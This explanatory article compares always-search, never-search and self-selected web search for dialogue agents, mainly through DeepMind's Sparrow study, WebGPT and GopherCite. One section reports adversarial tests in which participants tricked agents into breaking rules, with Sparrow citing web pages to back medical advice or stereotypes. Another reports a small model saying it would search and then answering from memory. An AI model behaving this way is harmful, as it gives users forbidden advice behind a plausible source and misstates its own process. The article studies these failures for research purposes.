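# Should dialogue agents search and cite evidence? Searching always, never, or when the agent chooses

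## What it means for a dialogue agent to search and cite

A dialogue agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that holds a conversation and answers a user's questions. When a user asks for a fact, the agent may answer from what the model learned from text during training. Researchers call this stored knowledge, or parametric knowledge, because it sits in the model's numerical parameters. The agent may instead search the web first, answer from what it finds, and show the user the page it relied on. The evidence is the passage or link shown beside the answer.

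Most commercial dialogue agents can now search for evidence and cite it. A developer can make the agent search before every answer, stop it from searching at all, or let it choose. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) compared these options in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, using Sparrow, a research agent that Google's DeepMind built to answer questions with evidence.

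### Where stored knowledge fails

A model has no information about events after its training ends unless somebody supplies it. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page from Anthropic, lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. If a company appointed a new chief executive in September 2026, that model's training data would not include the appointment.

Outdated knowledge explains only some of the errors models make. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) gave four models 783 short factual questions with web search switched off. Every question concerned a fact from before May 2024 and included a date, as in "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021", so no answer could have become outdated. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 75.5% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 73.1%, while two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 52.3% and 41.4%. Newer models may well do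 better, and Kale scored answers by matching them against a list of accepted wordings, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is phrased unusually. Even so, the best model missed about a quarter of the questions, all on facts that were already public when its training ended.

Rarity probably explains much of this. A model learns a fact from its training text, usually after the fact has appeared many times in different phrasings. Earth's radius appears in a great many textbooks and web pages, but the name of the person who ran a mid-sized firm in 2013 may appear in only a handful, so the model may never learn it reliably.

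These gaps are dangerous because the user cannot see them. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and a question about a chief executive makes some person's name likely whether or not the model ever learned the right one. The model states an invented name as confidently as a correct one. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), which announced Sparrow, warned that dialogue agents "can express inaccurate or invented information". A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, but to do that well it must detect that it lacks the fact.

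### One searched answer, step by step

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, contains a complete example in which Claude looks up when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born.

The model first decides to search and then writes a query, here "claude shannon birth date". The query usually differs from the user's own sentence, and in a conversation it often has to. One Sparrow user asked about the International Space Station and then asked, "What do they do up there?" The agent had to work out that "they" meant the astronauts before it could write a useful query.

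The search engine then returns results. In Anthropic's system, each result includes the page's address, title, content and date of last update. Most of that content is irrelevant to the question, so the system has to pick out the useful passages. Sparrow did this crudely, by cutting a fragment of up to 500 characters around the snippet that Google displayed for each result, and it drew on a single fragment for each answer. Current systems are more flexible. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write and run code to filter the results before reading them, while OpenAI lets its reasoning models open a page and search within it.

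The selected text goes into the model's context, which is everything the model can read as it writes its answer. The last step is to show the sources. Anthropic attaches to each cited claim a link, a page title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Google ties each citation to an exact stretch of the answer. In its example about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, the sentence naming Spain as the winner links to Al Jazeera, and the sentence about Spain's record number of titles links to the governing body, UEFA. OpenAI notes that its model often consults more web pages than it cites.

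This procedure doesn't confine the model to the passage. It can still draw on what it learned in training, and can mix the two within a sentence. In Anthropic's example, Claude's answer gives Shannon's date of birth and adds that he was born in Petoskey, Michigan. The quoted excerpt confirms the date but breaks off before giving a birthplace. The birthplace may have come from further down the same page or from training, and a user who reads only the excerpt can't tell which.

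### Three policies and three questions

Always search is a policy that forces a search before every answer and bases the answer on the result. Never search forces every answer to come from stored knowledge. Under self-selected search the agent decides, turn by turn, whether to look something up. (Sparrow's "choose search" was one version, and there are several ways to make the decision.)

Three user turns show how the policies differ. Glaese and colleagues used the first two as examples of when an agent should and should not search, and the third is modeled on Kale's questions about recent events.

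| User's turn | Always search | Never search | Self-selected search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How are you?" | Writes a query anyway and replies from whatever page comes back | Replies directly | Should reply directly |
| "What is the radius of Earth?" | Looks up the figure and shows the page | Gives about 6,371 km, with no source | Depends on the designer's rule |
| "Who runs company X now?" | Looks up the name and shows the page | Names whoever held the post in the training data, or declines | Should search |

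The greeting and the company question are easy to call. On the radius of Earth, designers disagree. Glaese and colleagues held that Sparrow should search and provide evidence for exactly this question, because it asks for a fact and a reader should be able to check the answer. Anthropic draws the line elsewhere. By its account Claude searches for things that are current or changing, such as news, prices, or details about organisations and people that might have changed, and answers directly on greetings, mathematics and established facts. By that rule the radius of Earth needs no search. (Nor, one would think, does the birth date of a man who died in 2001, which is what Claude looks up in Anthropic's own example.)

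Under Anthropic's rule, an agent should search when the model is unlikely to have the answer already, whereas under the Sparrow rule it should search when the user deserves to see a source. An agent that follows one rule faithfully can look careless by the standard of the other, so judging whether it "searched when it should not have" requires first deciding what searching is for.

### Why the comparison needs forced baselines

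An agent that chooses when to search produces only one answer per turn. If it answers from stored knowledge and gets a fact wrong, that answer alone does not show whether a search would have corrected it. If it searches and gets the fact right, it may have known the fact anyway. To judge the agent's choices, a researcher has to run the same questions with search forced every time and again with search forbidden.

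Suppose a hypothetical agent faces 100 questions. It would answer 60 correctly with or without a search, 25 only with a search, and 5 only from stored knowledge, because the search turns up a misleading page. It would get the last 10 wrong either way. The agent would answer 85 questions correctly if it always searched, 65 if it never searched, and 90 if it chose perfectly when to search.

Suppose the agent that chooses when to search scores 80. That is clearly better than never searching but worse than always searching, which requires no judgement. The baselines also show where each kind of error can occur. A missed search, where the agent answers from stored knowledge when it needed to look something up, can happen on 25 questions. Over-searching, where a search does not improve the answer, can happen on the other 75.

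An agent that chooses when to search can be more accurate than one that always searches only on questions where searching makes the answer worse, which in this example is 5 out of 100. If such questions are rare, most of the argument for letting an agent choose has to rest on something other than accuracy, such as lower cost, less delay, or not citing a web page in reply to a greeting.

The baselines have to come from the same model on the same questions; otherwise the comparison also reflects differences between models. The choice of baselines matters too. Kale ran each model on the 783 older questions with search off and again with search available, but in the second condition the model decided whether to use it. This compares never searching with searching when the model chooses, so it does not show what would have happened if the models had been forced to search every time.

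### What developers can set today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their models through an API, which lets a developer's program send requests to a model. A developer who wants web search adds it to the request as a tool. In all three companies' documentation, the model then normally decides whether to search (self-selected search). OpenAI says the model decides automatically whether to use a tool, and typically searches when a request needs information from after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a default setting, "auto", under which Claude decides on each turn whether to use a tool. Google says the model determines whether a search can improve the answer.

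Developers can easily switch search off on any platform by leaving the tool out of the request. The way to require a search varies more. OpenAI's *Class ToolChoiceOptions*, a reference page for programmers, defines a "required" setting that makes the model call at least one tool, so the model always searches if web search is the only tool available. OpenAI also still offers an older interface, Chat Completions, whose search model always retrieves information from the web before responding.

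Anthropic has comparable settings, but not all of them work on its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, forcing a tool call on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 returns an error, while the settings that leave the choice to the model or forbid tools still work. A developer who wants one of these models to search every time has to put that in the instructions, and Anthropic suggests the wording "Always call a tool first before responding." This instruction makes a search more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The reliable alternative is for the developer's own program to run the search and add the results to the request. Google's list of settings includes "auto", "any" and "none", but doesn't specify whether "any" forces the model to run a Google search.

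Instructions can also make an agent search less. Anthropic has published a sample prompt that tells Claude to answer as much as it can from existing knowledge and to search only when it cannot answer confidently, with the remark that Claude can be over-eager to call tools. So two products built on the same Claude model may search at quite different rates, even though both use "self-selected search".

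### Plausible, supported, correct, preferred

Studies of search and citation report several scores that sound alike but measure different things. Glaese and colleagues asked paid raters whether each response was plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true. When a response came with evidence, they also asked whether it was supported, meaning that the evidence convinced the rater the answer was right. Neither question required the rater to check anything elsewhere. DeepMind asked these questions instead of whether the answer was correct because correctness is difficult to verify, even for experts.

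An answer is correct if its claim is true, regardless of what evidence the agent shows. Correctness is therefore separate from both of the raters' questions. For example, an answer that names an invented chief executive can be plausible because the name is believable, but it is false.

An answer can be supported without being correct, and vice versa. Suppose company X changed its chief executive in September, but a business directory still lists the old one. An agent that searches, finds the directory and quotes it accurately gives a supported answer, because the passage would convince a reader, but the answer is false. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that supported statements are not necessarily correct, and they did not study whether Sparrow's sources were trustworthy. An agent that never searches and gives Earth's radius as about 6,371 km is correct but offers no evidence for its answer.

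The preference rate is how often raters pick one system's answer over the others shown. It is a relative measure, so a poor answer can still win if the others are worse. Its meaning also depends on how many answers are compared. A rate of 50% is no better than chance when raters choose between two answers, but well above the one-third expected by chance when they choose among three.

Support is also an awkward measure for comparing the three policies, since raters can only score it when the agent shows evidence. An agent that never searches gets no score, and one that chooses when to search could score very high by showing evidence only on easy questions and answering the hard ones from stored knowledge. Glaese and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking raters, before they saw any responses, whether the agent should search the internet for that turn. These judgements also let the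 researchers measure how often an agent showed evidence when raters thought the question called for it.

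## The Sparrow experiment: three search policies compared

DeepMind published its Sparrow study in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher who co-wrote the study, told VentureBeat that the company had not deployed Sparrow because the model had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types".

Besides studying search, Glaese and colleagues tried to make the agent obey 23 written rules, such as not giving medical advice and not pretending to be human. Their study matters for search policy because they used one language model to build agents that always searched, never searched or chose when to search, then showed human raters the agents' answers side by side.

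### How Sparrow searched

The language model was DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which had been trained to continue text. To turn it into a dialogue agent, the researchers wrote a sample conversation in which an agent behaves well, put the real conversation after it in the same format, and labelled each turn with its speaker. When this script reached the agent's label, the model continued it by writing the agent's reply. Glaese and colleagues call this version, which had no further training, dialogue-prompted Chinchilla (DPC).

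To let the agent search, Sparrow's developers added two speakers to the script, Search Query and Search Result. The model writes the Search Query turn. A program sends the query to Google, extracts a passage of up to 500 characters from the results and inserts it as the Search Result turn. The model then writes the agent's reply with the passage in its context. In the paper's example, a user asks for the tallest building in the EU. The model writes the query "tallest building in the EU", and Google returns a Wikipedia list. The agent replies that the tallest is the Varso Tower in Warsaw, at 310 metres, and the user sees the Wikipedia passage with the reply.

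Raters could therefore judge whether an answer was supported by reading the same passage the model had read, without opening a web page. But each answer rested on one passage, and nothing checked whether the passages for different answers agreed. In a conversation that DeepMind released with the study, a user asked how far it is around the Earth, and Sparrow gave 24,859.73 miles from pole to pole. The user then asked how long it would take to walk that distance. Sparrow used a different page and answered that the polar route would take 344.69 days at 3 miles per hour. That page assumed a polar distance of 24,817.971 miles, whereas the distance in Sparrow's previous answer would have taken 345.27 days. The error is trivial, and DeepMind's graders marked both answers true and both passages supportive.

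This script makes it easy to force a policy. To make the model always search, the program writes the Search Query label after every user turn, so the model has to produce a query and then answer from the result. To make it never search, the program writes the agent's label right after each user turn.

### Two ways to choose

The simpler way to let the agent choose, which the paper calls "choose search", uses the same labels. After the user's turn, the program compares the probabilities that the language model assigns to the label Search Query and to the agent's label, and continues with the more likely one. This takes little compute, since the agent writes one answer and runs at most one search. However, the probabilities reflect which speaker would normally come next in a script like this one, and don't directly measure whether the model can answer correctly without searching. The agent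 might search even when it can, because the question resembles ones that usually precede a search.

The other way is reranking, in which the agent writes several candidate answers, half after a search and half without one, and reward models score them all. The user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The number after the @ sign in an agent's label is the number of candidates, so an @8 agent writes four answers with evidence and four without. If the highest-scoring answer has a passage attached, the agent has in effect chosen to use evidence.

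An agent that chooses by reranking still searches on every turn, because it has to run the searches before it can compare the results. It chooses only whether to use and show the evidence. It is no faster than always searching and costs more, because it writes eight answers and shows one.

Reranking also has the advantage of picking the best of several drafts, which is separate from any benefit of choosing when to search. An agent that wrote eight answers using search and showed the best would probably beat one that showed its first, even though both always search. This makes several of the study's results harder to interpret.

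### How raters' picks trained the choice

The reward models learned from human judgements. A preference model predicted which answer a rater would pick, and a rule model predicted whether an answer broke one of the rules. To train the preference model, the researchers showed paid raters an unfinished conversation and four possible next turns, two with evidence and two without. The raters picked the best turn, and the conversation continued from it.

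Each pick gave information about both the wording of the answer and whether it should include evidence. If raters usually prefer a plain reply to "How are you?" over one with a web page attached, the preference model learns to score evidence lower for greetings. If they usually prefer a sourced figure for the radius of Earth, it learns to score evidence higher for similar questions. The researchers did not give the model a list of turns that needed a search. They did ask raters whether each turn called for one, but they used those answers to evaluate the agent.

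The preference model therefore learned when people like to see evidence, which may not be when the agent's stored knowledge is unreliable. A rater may not notice that a fluent answer without evidence is false, and may prefer it to a clumsy answer drawn from a good source.

The researchers also trained Chinchilla further in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples of good dialogue. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, the reward models score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. During RL, a random draw decided whether the agent searched on a given turn, so training could improve its answers with and without evidence but did not teach it when to search. Reranking made that decision for the RL agents. The simplest of them, RL@2, compared one answer with evidence to one without. The full version of Sparrow was RL@8.

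### The three-way preference test

To test whether people preferred the resulting agents, Glaese and colleagues assembled 200 opening turns. They sampled 100 from ELI5, a collection of online questions asking for simple explanations, after filtering out toxic content. The other 100 came from conversations in which annotators had been told to ask Sparrow factual questions. For each turn, raters picked the best of three answers. One came from the agent under test and the other two from the prompted baselines, DPC with always search and DPC with never search.

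The researchers showed raters three answers because they worried that raters given only two would habitually pick the one with evidence, or the one without, and stop reading carefully. With three answers, at least two either both have evidence or both lack it, so a rater who prefers evidence often still has to compare two sourced answers.

Including a third answer greatly reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a rater always picks an answer with evidence and chooses at random when there are two. If the agent under test showed evidence on 84% of turns, this rater would pick it 42% of the time, even if its answers were no better than the others. A rater without this habit would be expected to pick it a third of the time. In a two-way test against the agent that never searches, where chance is 50%, the biased rater would pick the agent under test about 92% of the time, because it would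 win all of the turns where it showed evidence and half of the rest.

The paper plots the preference rates without giving the numbers. Glaese and colleagues report in the text that RL@8 had the highest rate of all the agents, and that reranking raised the rate for the prompted, SFT and RL agents.

RL@8 had advantages over the baselines besides choosing when to search, so its win doesn't show that choosing is the better policy. Sparrow had gone through reinforcement learning and showed the best of eight drafts, while each baseline was an agent without that training showing its only draft. The reward models that selected Sparrow's answers had also learned to predict raters' picks in a very similar task. Reranking helped even the agent with no further training, so training can't be the whole explanation. But an agent that reranks both chooses whether to show evidence and picks its best draft,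 so its results don't separate the two effects.

### Supported answers, and turns with no evidence

The study's figures on evidence are more informative. During the preference test, raters also judged whether each answer with evidence was plausible and supported by that evidence. For the turns that raters thought called for facts, Glaese and colleagues report how often each agent showed evidence and how often those answers were judged both plausible and supported. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all fact-seeking turns on which the user got a plausible answer supported by its evidence, a figure the paper does not report.

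| Agent | How it decided to use evidence | Supported and plausible when evidence was shown | Fact-seeking turns with evidence | Supported and plausible, out of all fact-seeking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPC, always search | Forced | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| DPC, choose search | Likelier label | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| SFT, choose search | Likelier label | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| RL@2 | Reranking 2 answers | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
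| DPC@8 | Reranking 8 answers | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| SFT@8 | Reranking 8 answers | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| RL@8 (Sparrow) | Reranking 8 answers | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The fairest comparison of policies is between the two DPC agents at the top, because both use the same model with no further training and write a single answer. When the choosing agent showed evidence, raters found its answer supported and plausible 70% of the time, against 61% for the agent that always searched. But the choosing agent showed no evidence on 30% of the turns that called for it, so it gave a supported answer on 49% of all fact-seeking turns, compared with 61% for the agent that always searched.

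The choosing agent may have scored higher per citation because it searched on easier questions. If both agents gave supported answers on 70% of the turns where both searched, then to reach 61% overall, the agent that always searched would have needed supported answers on about 40% of the turns the other agent skipped. The skipped turns would then be harder than average, but searching on them would still have produced some supported answers. The paper does not break the results down this way, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

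Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not fix the problem. The SFT agent that chose by comparing labels showed evidence on 84% of fact-seeking turns, more often than its DPC counterpart, but its evidence was less often convincing. Its overall figure of 48% was practically the same as the DPC agent's.

DPC@8, which used reranking, did better. It gave supported answers on 62% of fact-seeking turns, about the same as always searching with the same model, but it showed evidence less often, so a user would have seen fewer unconvincing citations. Some of the improvement must come from having four searched drafts to pick from. The main comparison did not include an always-search version of DPC with reranking, which would have separated this effect from the effect of choosing when to search.

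The two agents that combined further training with eight drafts had the best overall figures, and SFT@8 was slightly ahead of Sparrow because it showed evidence more often. The paper's caption labels the margins of error as 90% intervals, but they match a single standard error, so they should be about 1.6 times as wide. The margin for Sparrow's 78% should be about 4.6 points, not 2.8.

A rough calculation that treats the turns as independent suggests that the choosing DPC agent's 12-point deficit against always search is too large to be due to chance. The same is probably true of SFT@8's 8-point lead. Sparrow's lead of about 5 points could easily be noise, as could the gap between Sparrow and SFT@8. Many turns come from the same conversations, so they are not independent, which makes the small differences even less certain.

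Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence on about 66% of all the factual questions in the test. DeepMind announced that Sparrow does this 78% of the time when someone asks a factual question, but in the paper the 78% covers only the turns on which Sparrow showed evidence.

That lower figure measures support rather than overall quality. It counts every answer without evidence as a failure, even if the answer was true or the agent had good reason to decline.

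### Did Sparrow search when raters wanted it to?

Sparrow still left about one in six fact-seeking turns without evidence. To see whether it was choosing sensibly when to use evidence, Glaese and colleagues compared its choices with raters' judgments of whether each turn needed outside knowledge. Most of their test questions called for facts, so they added 100 conversational openers by asking Chinchilla for questions one might ask a person. Sparrow and the raters agreed on more than 90% of the 631 turns. The researchers considered this particularly strong because Sparrow had been trained only on raters' preferences between answers.

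In 7% of cases, raters thought the turn needed evidence and Sparrow showed none. That leaves roughly 3% or less in which it showed evidence that raters thought unnecessary. The 7% is consistent with the one-in-six figure because it is a share of all 631 turns, including many that needed no search, while one in six is a share of fact-seeking turns only. Seven percent of 631 is about 44 turns, and Sparrow's evidence figures imply about 42 fact-seeking turns with no evidence. One in six is the more relevant number for a user who mostly asks about facts.

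In 51% of these omissions, the raters decided after reading Sparrow's reply that evidence would not have been useful after all. Glaese and colleagues found three common explanations for the rest. Sparrow rightly declined to answer some questions, often medical ones, because an answer would have broken a rule. For others, all the search results were poor, so reranking favoured an answer without them. The remaining explanation was labelling errors by the raters.

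The raters' changes of mind are weaker evidence than they look, because a person who has just read a confident, fluent reply may feel that it needs no source, and would probably feel the same if the reply were false. The test also used raters' opinions as its standard throughout, so it shows that Sparrow learned when people expect a source, as its designers intended, but not whether Sparrow could detect when its stored knowledge was wrong.

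### Were the answers more often correct?

Glaese and colleagues did check some answers for truth in a separate, smaller study. They asked participants to hold free conversations made up of factual questions and follow-ups, 100 with DPC set to never search and 100 with Sparrow. Some of the researchers then graded each answer on a five-point scale from false to true, using general knowledge and outside sources. They left out small talk and any answer they were unsure about.

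The authors graded 63% of Sparrow's answers as fully true, against 44% for the agent that never searched. With mostly true answers included, the figures were 82% and 63%. By this measure, Sparrow gave about half as many false or mostly false answers (18% against 37%).

An improvement that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to tell what caused it because Sparrow differed from the other agent in three ways: it could search, it had been trained with reinforcement learning, and it showed the best of eight drafts. The researchers claimed only "some evidence" that answering from search results and training for good evidence makes answers more correct. The comparison didn't include an always-search agent, so it can't show whether choosing when to search made answers more or less accurate than searching every time.

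DeepMind did train a version of Sparrow that always searched, which Glaese and colleagues compared with GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quotations. Raters found this version of Sparrow's answers supported and plausible 54% of the time, but they judged a different set of questions under a different rating procedure, so the figure can't replace the missing comparison.

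When Sparrow searches and answers correctly, the search may not be the reason, as one of the released conversations shows. The user asked why the distance around the equator is greater than the distance around the poles. Sparrow correctly explained that the Earth bulges at the equator, but the passage it showed gave only the polar circumference and some history of how people had measured it. DeepMind's graders marked the answer true and the evidence mostly unsupportive or irrelevant. Sparrow had probably learned the explanation in training and would have given it without searching.

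Glaese and colleagues graded their own system, and an attached passage would usually have revealed which agent had written an answer. Participants asked whatever they liked, so the two agents did not face the same questions. The researchers describe the grades as "cursory" and warn readers not to treat them as reliable. The questions were not designed to be difficult, and the researchers say that anyone trying to catch Sparrow in an error would soon succeed.

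The graders also ignored whether an answer was helpful. When one user asked what dishes to make with edamame, Sparrow replied that it was a computer program and knew no recipes, then said there were some recipes "here" without naming any. The passage below the reply listed a few salads, and the graders marked the reply true. An agent can therefore do well on this measure while leaving the user to find the answer in the source.

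### Did people trust it more?

At the end of each conversation, participants rated the agent's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. They rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations and the agent that never searched in 54%. The share of "very trustworthy" ratings was 34% for Sparrow and 23% for the other agent.

Each participant talked to both agents in random order, so a generally trusting person would affect both scores. The researchers made every reply take at least six seconds, because people might otherwise have judged the agents partly on speed.

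Even so, the 15-point difference does not show that citations make people more trusting. Sparrow's answers were also more often true, and it was trained to write the kind of answer that raters like, either of which could have raised its score. Isolating the effect of the citations would require showing people the same answers with and without them, as some later studies do.

It is also unclear how closely participants read the evidence. The person who asked about the equator received an irrelevant passage. Later in the same conversation, Sparrow said that there is ice at the North Pole all year round, and the graders again found the passage mostly unsupportive or irrelevant. The participant still rated the agent's trustworthiness "Very Good". That rating may have been fair, since most of the other passages in the conversation did support the answers.

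### Convincing sources for answers Sparrow should not have given

In another part of the study, Glaese and colleagues asked participants to trick the agents into breaking specific rules. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations, and the original prompted model did so about three times as often. However, training did not reduce violations of the rules against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions.

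The researchers suspected that search was partly responsible. Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support its answers on medical and financial topics, and sometimes found pages that supported a stereotype. The researchers had not blocked internet forums, so almost any opinion was likely to have a source. If a user described a symptom and asked what to take for it, Sparrow could find a page recommending a remedy, repeat the recommendation and quote the page accurately. A rater would have good reason to call that answer supported and plausible, even though one of Sparrow's rules forbade any medical advice.

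The preference model's training could have made this worse. Many of the raters who picked the best answers had never worked on the rule-breaking task, and may not have known that an answer they liked broke a rule. Their picks would then have trained the preference model to give high scores to well-sourced medical advice. The rule model was supposed to counteract this, but the researchers had collected less training data for these five rules, partly to protect raters from distressing material. They offered all of these as possible explanations and did not test how much each contributed.

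Search does not always lead to a violation. Sparrow correctly declined some of the medical questions on which it showed no evidence. The study did not compare how often the same trained agent broke rules with and without search, so it does not show how many of the violations would have happened anyway.

Blocking forums would remove some of the worst sources, but someone would still have to judge whether the rest are reliable. Sparrow's raters did not have to judge the reliability of sources. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health and the MIT Media Lab who was not involved in the project, told VentureBeat that Google's results may be inaccurate and biased, and that "deciding which one is a reliable source is tricky".

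## The case for always searching and citing

People who want agents to search and cite every time argue that nobody can properly check an answer that comes without evidence. Sparrow sometimes backed bad medical advice with a bad web page, but a user who sees that a remedy comes from a forum can discount it. A model that never searches can give the same advice from stored knowledge, and the user has no idea where it came from. Supporters of constant searching add that a model is a poor judge of what it knows, so developers should not let it decide when to look something up.

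### Checking a claim against a quotation

In *GopherCite*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) compared two answers to the question of how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher, a DeepMind language model working from stored knowledge, listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. It made up the 1936 date, and nothing in its answer distinguished that date from the two correct ones. GopherCite, a version of Gopher that DeepMind had trained to search and quote, answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gave 1932 and 1980. A reader who knows nothing about the Olympics can check that answer against the passage in seconds.

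Developers face the same problem on a larger scale, because they train models on people's judgments of answers. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, they will reward answers that sound right, and the model will learn to produce those. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on GopherCite and Sparrow, said on the AXRP podcast (*Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, 2022) that asking a person to judge a bare answer to a question such as how long George Washington lived "is stupid". In his view, the person first needs information they can trust, so they can check the model's answer against it.

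OpenAI researchers had made a similar argument a few months earlier in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). A factual claim can be technical, subjective or vague, so two raters who research it independently may well reach different conclusions. The researchers instead asked raters to judge how well a set of sources supports the claim. Clear instructions are possible for this narrower task, which should make raters agree more often and make each judgment more useful for training. Two of their raters still agreed only 73% of the time, and the study does not report how often raters agreed without references.

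The argument applies whether or not the supervisor is human. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's internal computation may contain signs that it is making something up, but a supervisor given only the finished text never sees them.

A link is less useful than a quotation, because the reader still has to find the relevant passage. Rewording also slows readers down. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) timed people as they checked cited sentences against their sources. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, and some of the more heavily rewritten answers took up to three times as long.

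*Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that instead of guessing, an agent should find a primary source and answer with an exact quotation, which the user could expand to see the whole document. The author considers today's citation links better than nothing but says that people rarely open them. Copyright may be an obstacle. According to a commenter, Claude's instructions on Anthropic's website forbid it to quote more than 15 words.

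### How WebGPT learned to collect quotations

OpenAI tried to put this argument into practice with WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which it operated by writing commands such as "Search", "Find in page" and "Quote". When the model quoted text, the program checked that the text appeared on the page and saved it with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model received the question and its saved quotations and wrote an answer with numbered references. It could not write an answer without at least one quotation.

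GPT-3 could not use such a browser, so the researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 examples of people using the browser to answer questions. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which raters saw two answers to the same question with their references. Raters were asked to judge how trustworthy the sources were and mark how well they supported each claim before choosing the better answer overall. Each comparison took about ten minutes. The researchers used only the final choices to train a reward model, which the best version of WebGPT used to choose among 64 answers to each question.

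In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those written by the people it had learned from. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, the collection that also supplied half of Sparrow's test questions. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to Reddit users' top-voted answers 69% of the time, even though the researchers had removed WebGPT's citations to make the comparison fair.

These wins don't show that searching made the answers more accurate, since raters also cared about clarity and usefulness. A smaller test in the paper's appendix is more relevant. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer trivia questions from stored knowledge, then fine-tuned it again in the same way with WebGPT's answer to each question included. Including WebGPT's answers raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5% overall, and from 39.0% to 52.4% on questions that did not overlap with the trivia dataset's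 training questions or answers. WebGPT wrote only one answer per question in this test, so the improvement can't come from picking the best of several drafts, as some of Sparrow's may have. WebGPT's training on human browsing might still account for part of the improvement.

### How GopherCite learned to quote

GopherCite passed the user's question to Google unchanged and read long extracts from the pages that came back, without browsing further. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to write a claim, the title of a page and a passage from that page, in a fixed format. As it wrote the passage, the program allowed only words that continued an exact quotation from the source, so GopherCite could not misquote.

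Raters compared pairs of these answers and judged whether each was plausible and supported, the same two questions that DeepMind later used for Sparrow. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 pairs. The model received only the quotation, not the full page, so that it would score the answer on the same information a user has.

Raters found GopherCite's best answers to factual questions typed into Google both plausible and supported 80% of the time. Human-written answers, shown with a Wikipedia passage, scored 83.5%. When raters chose between the two, they preferred GopherCite's answer 49.5% of the time. On ELI5 questions, GopherCite scored 67%, and raters preferred its answers to popular Reddit answers with links 42.9% of the time. The final comparisons used only 115 and 121 questions, so the margins of error are 6 to 8 points.

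Much of this performance came from reranking. On the Google questions, the model scored 80% with the best of 64 drafts but only 50% with its first draft. Always searching gave GopherCite material to quote, but it needed the reward model to find drafts whose quotations supported the claim.

### What GopherCite gained by declining

GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model scored even its best draft below a chosen threshold. Declining about 30% of the questions raised the share of supported and plausible answers among those it attempted from 80% to 90% on the Google questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5.

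The figures imply that GopherCite loses many good answers when it declines questions. Out of 100 Google questions, it would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it attempted them all. If it declined 30, it would give 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, withholding 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The balance is better on ELI5, where it would lose about 11 good answers and avoid 19 bad ones. Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad answer is.

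Menick and colleagues also tried declining to answer whenever the answering model had assigned a low probability to its answer. This worked less well for catching weak answers than using the reward model, a separate model that evaluated the claim together with its evidence.

### Why supporters would not leave the choice to the model

An agent that chooses when to search has to recognise the questions it would get wrong without searching. Supporters of always searching think models do this badly. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a confident wrong answer as "an error that the model does not know it makes". A system that searches only when the model hesitates will not catch such an error.

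The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions, some of which used invented words or gave ordinary words new meanings. They measured how well DeepSeek V4 Flash's uncertainty separated its wrong answers from its correct ones. When they compared a wrong answer with a correct one, the model's stated confidence was lower for the wrong answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Disagreement among ten repeated answers was no better at separating them. For ordinary words with new meanings, stated confidence did slightly worse than chance.

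Other studies find overconfidence on practical tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also reports overconfidence in every model tested, and newer models were not reliably better. Neither study involved web search, so they only suggest what might happen when an agent decides whether to look up a fact. Training can help. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models learned, to some extent, to identify the limits of their knowledge.

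### Small models that search every time

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for requiring agents to search rather than letting them choose when to. It first reports that smaller Qwen3 models search less than larger ones, even though they know less and so should search more often. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page, the 1.7-billion-parameter model made 1.72 searches per question and the 32-billion-parameter model made 3.02.

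One question was which country the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born in. The large model looked up the director, Sergio Corbucci, and then his birthplace, Italy. The small model wrote that it needed to search but didn't, and wrongly named Sergio Leone as the director from memory.

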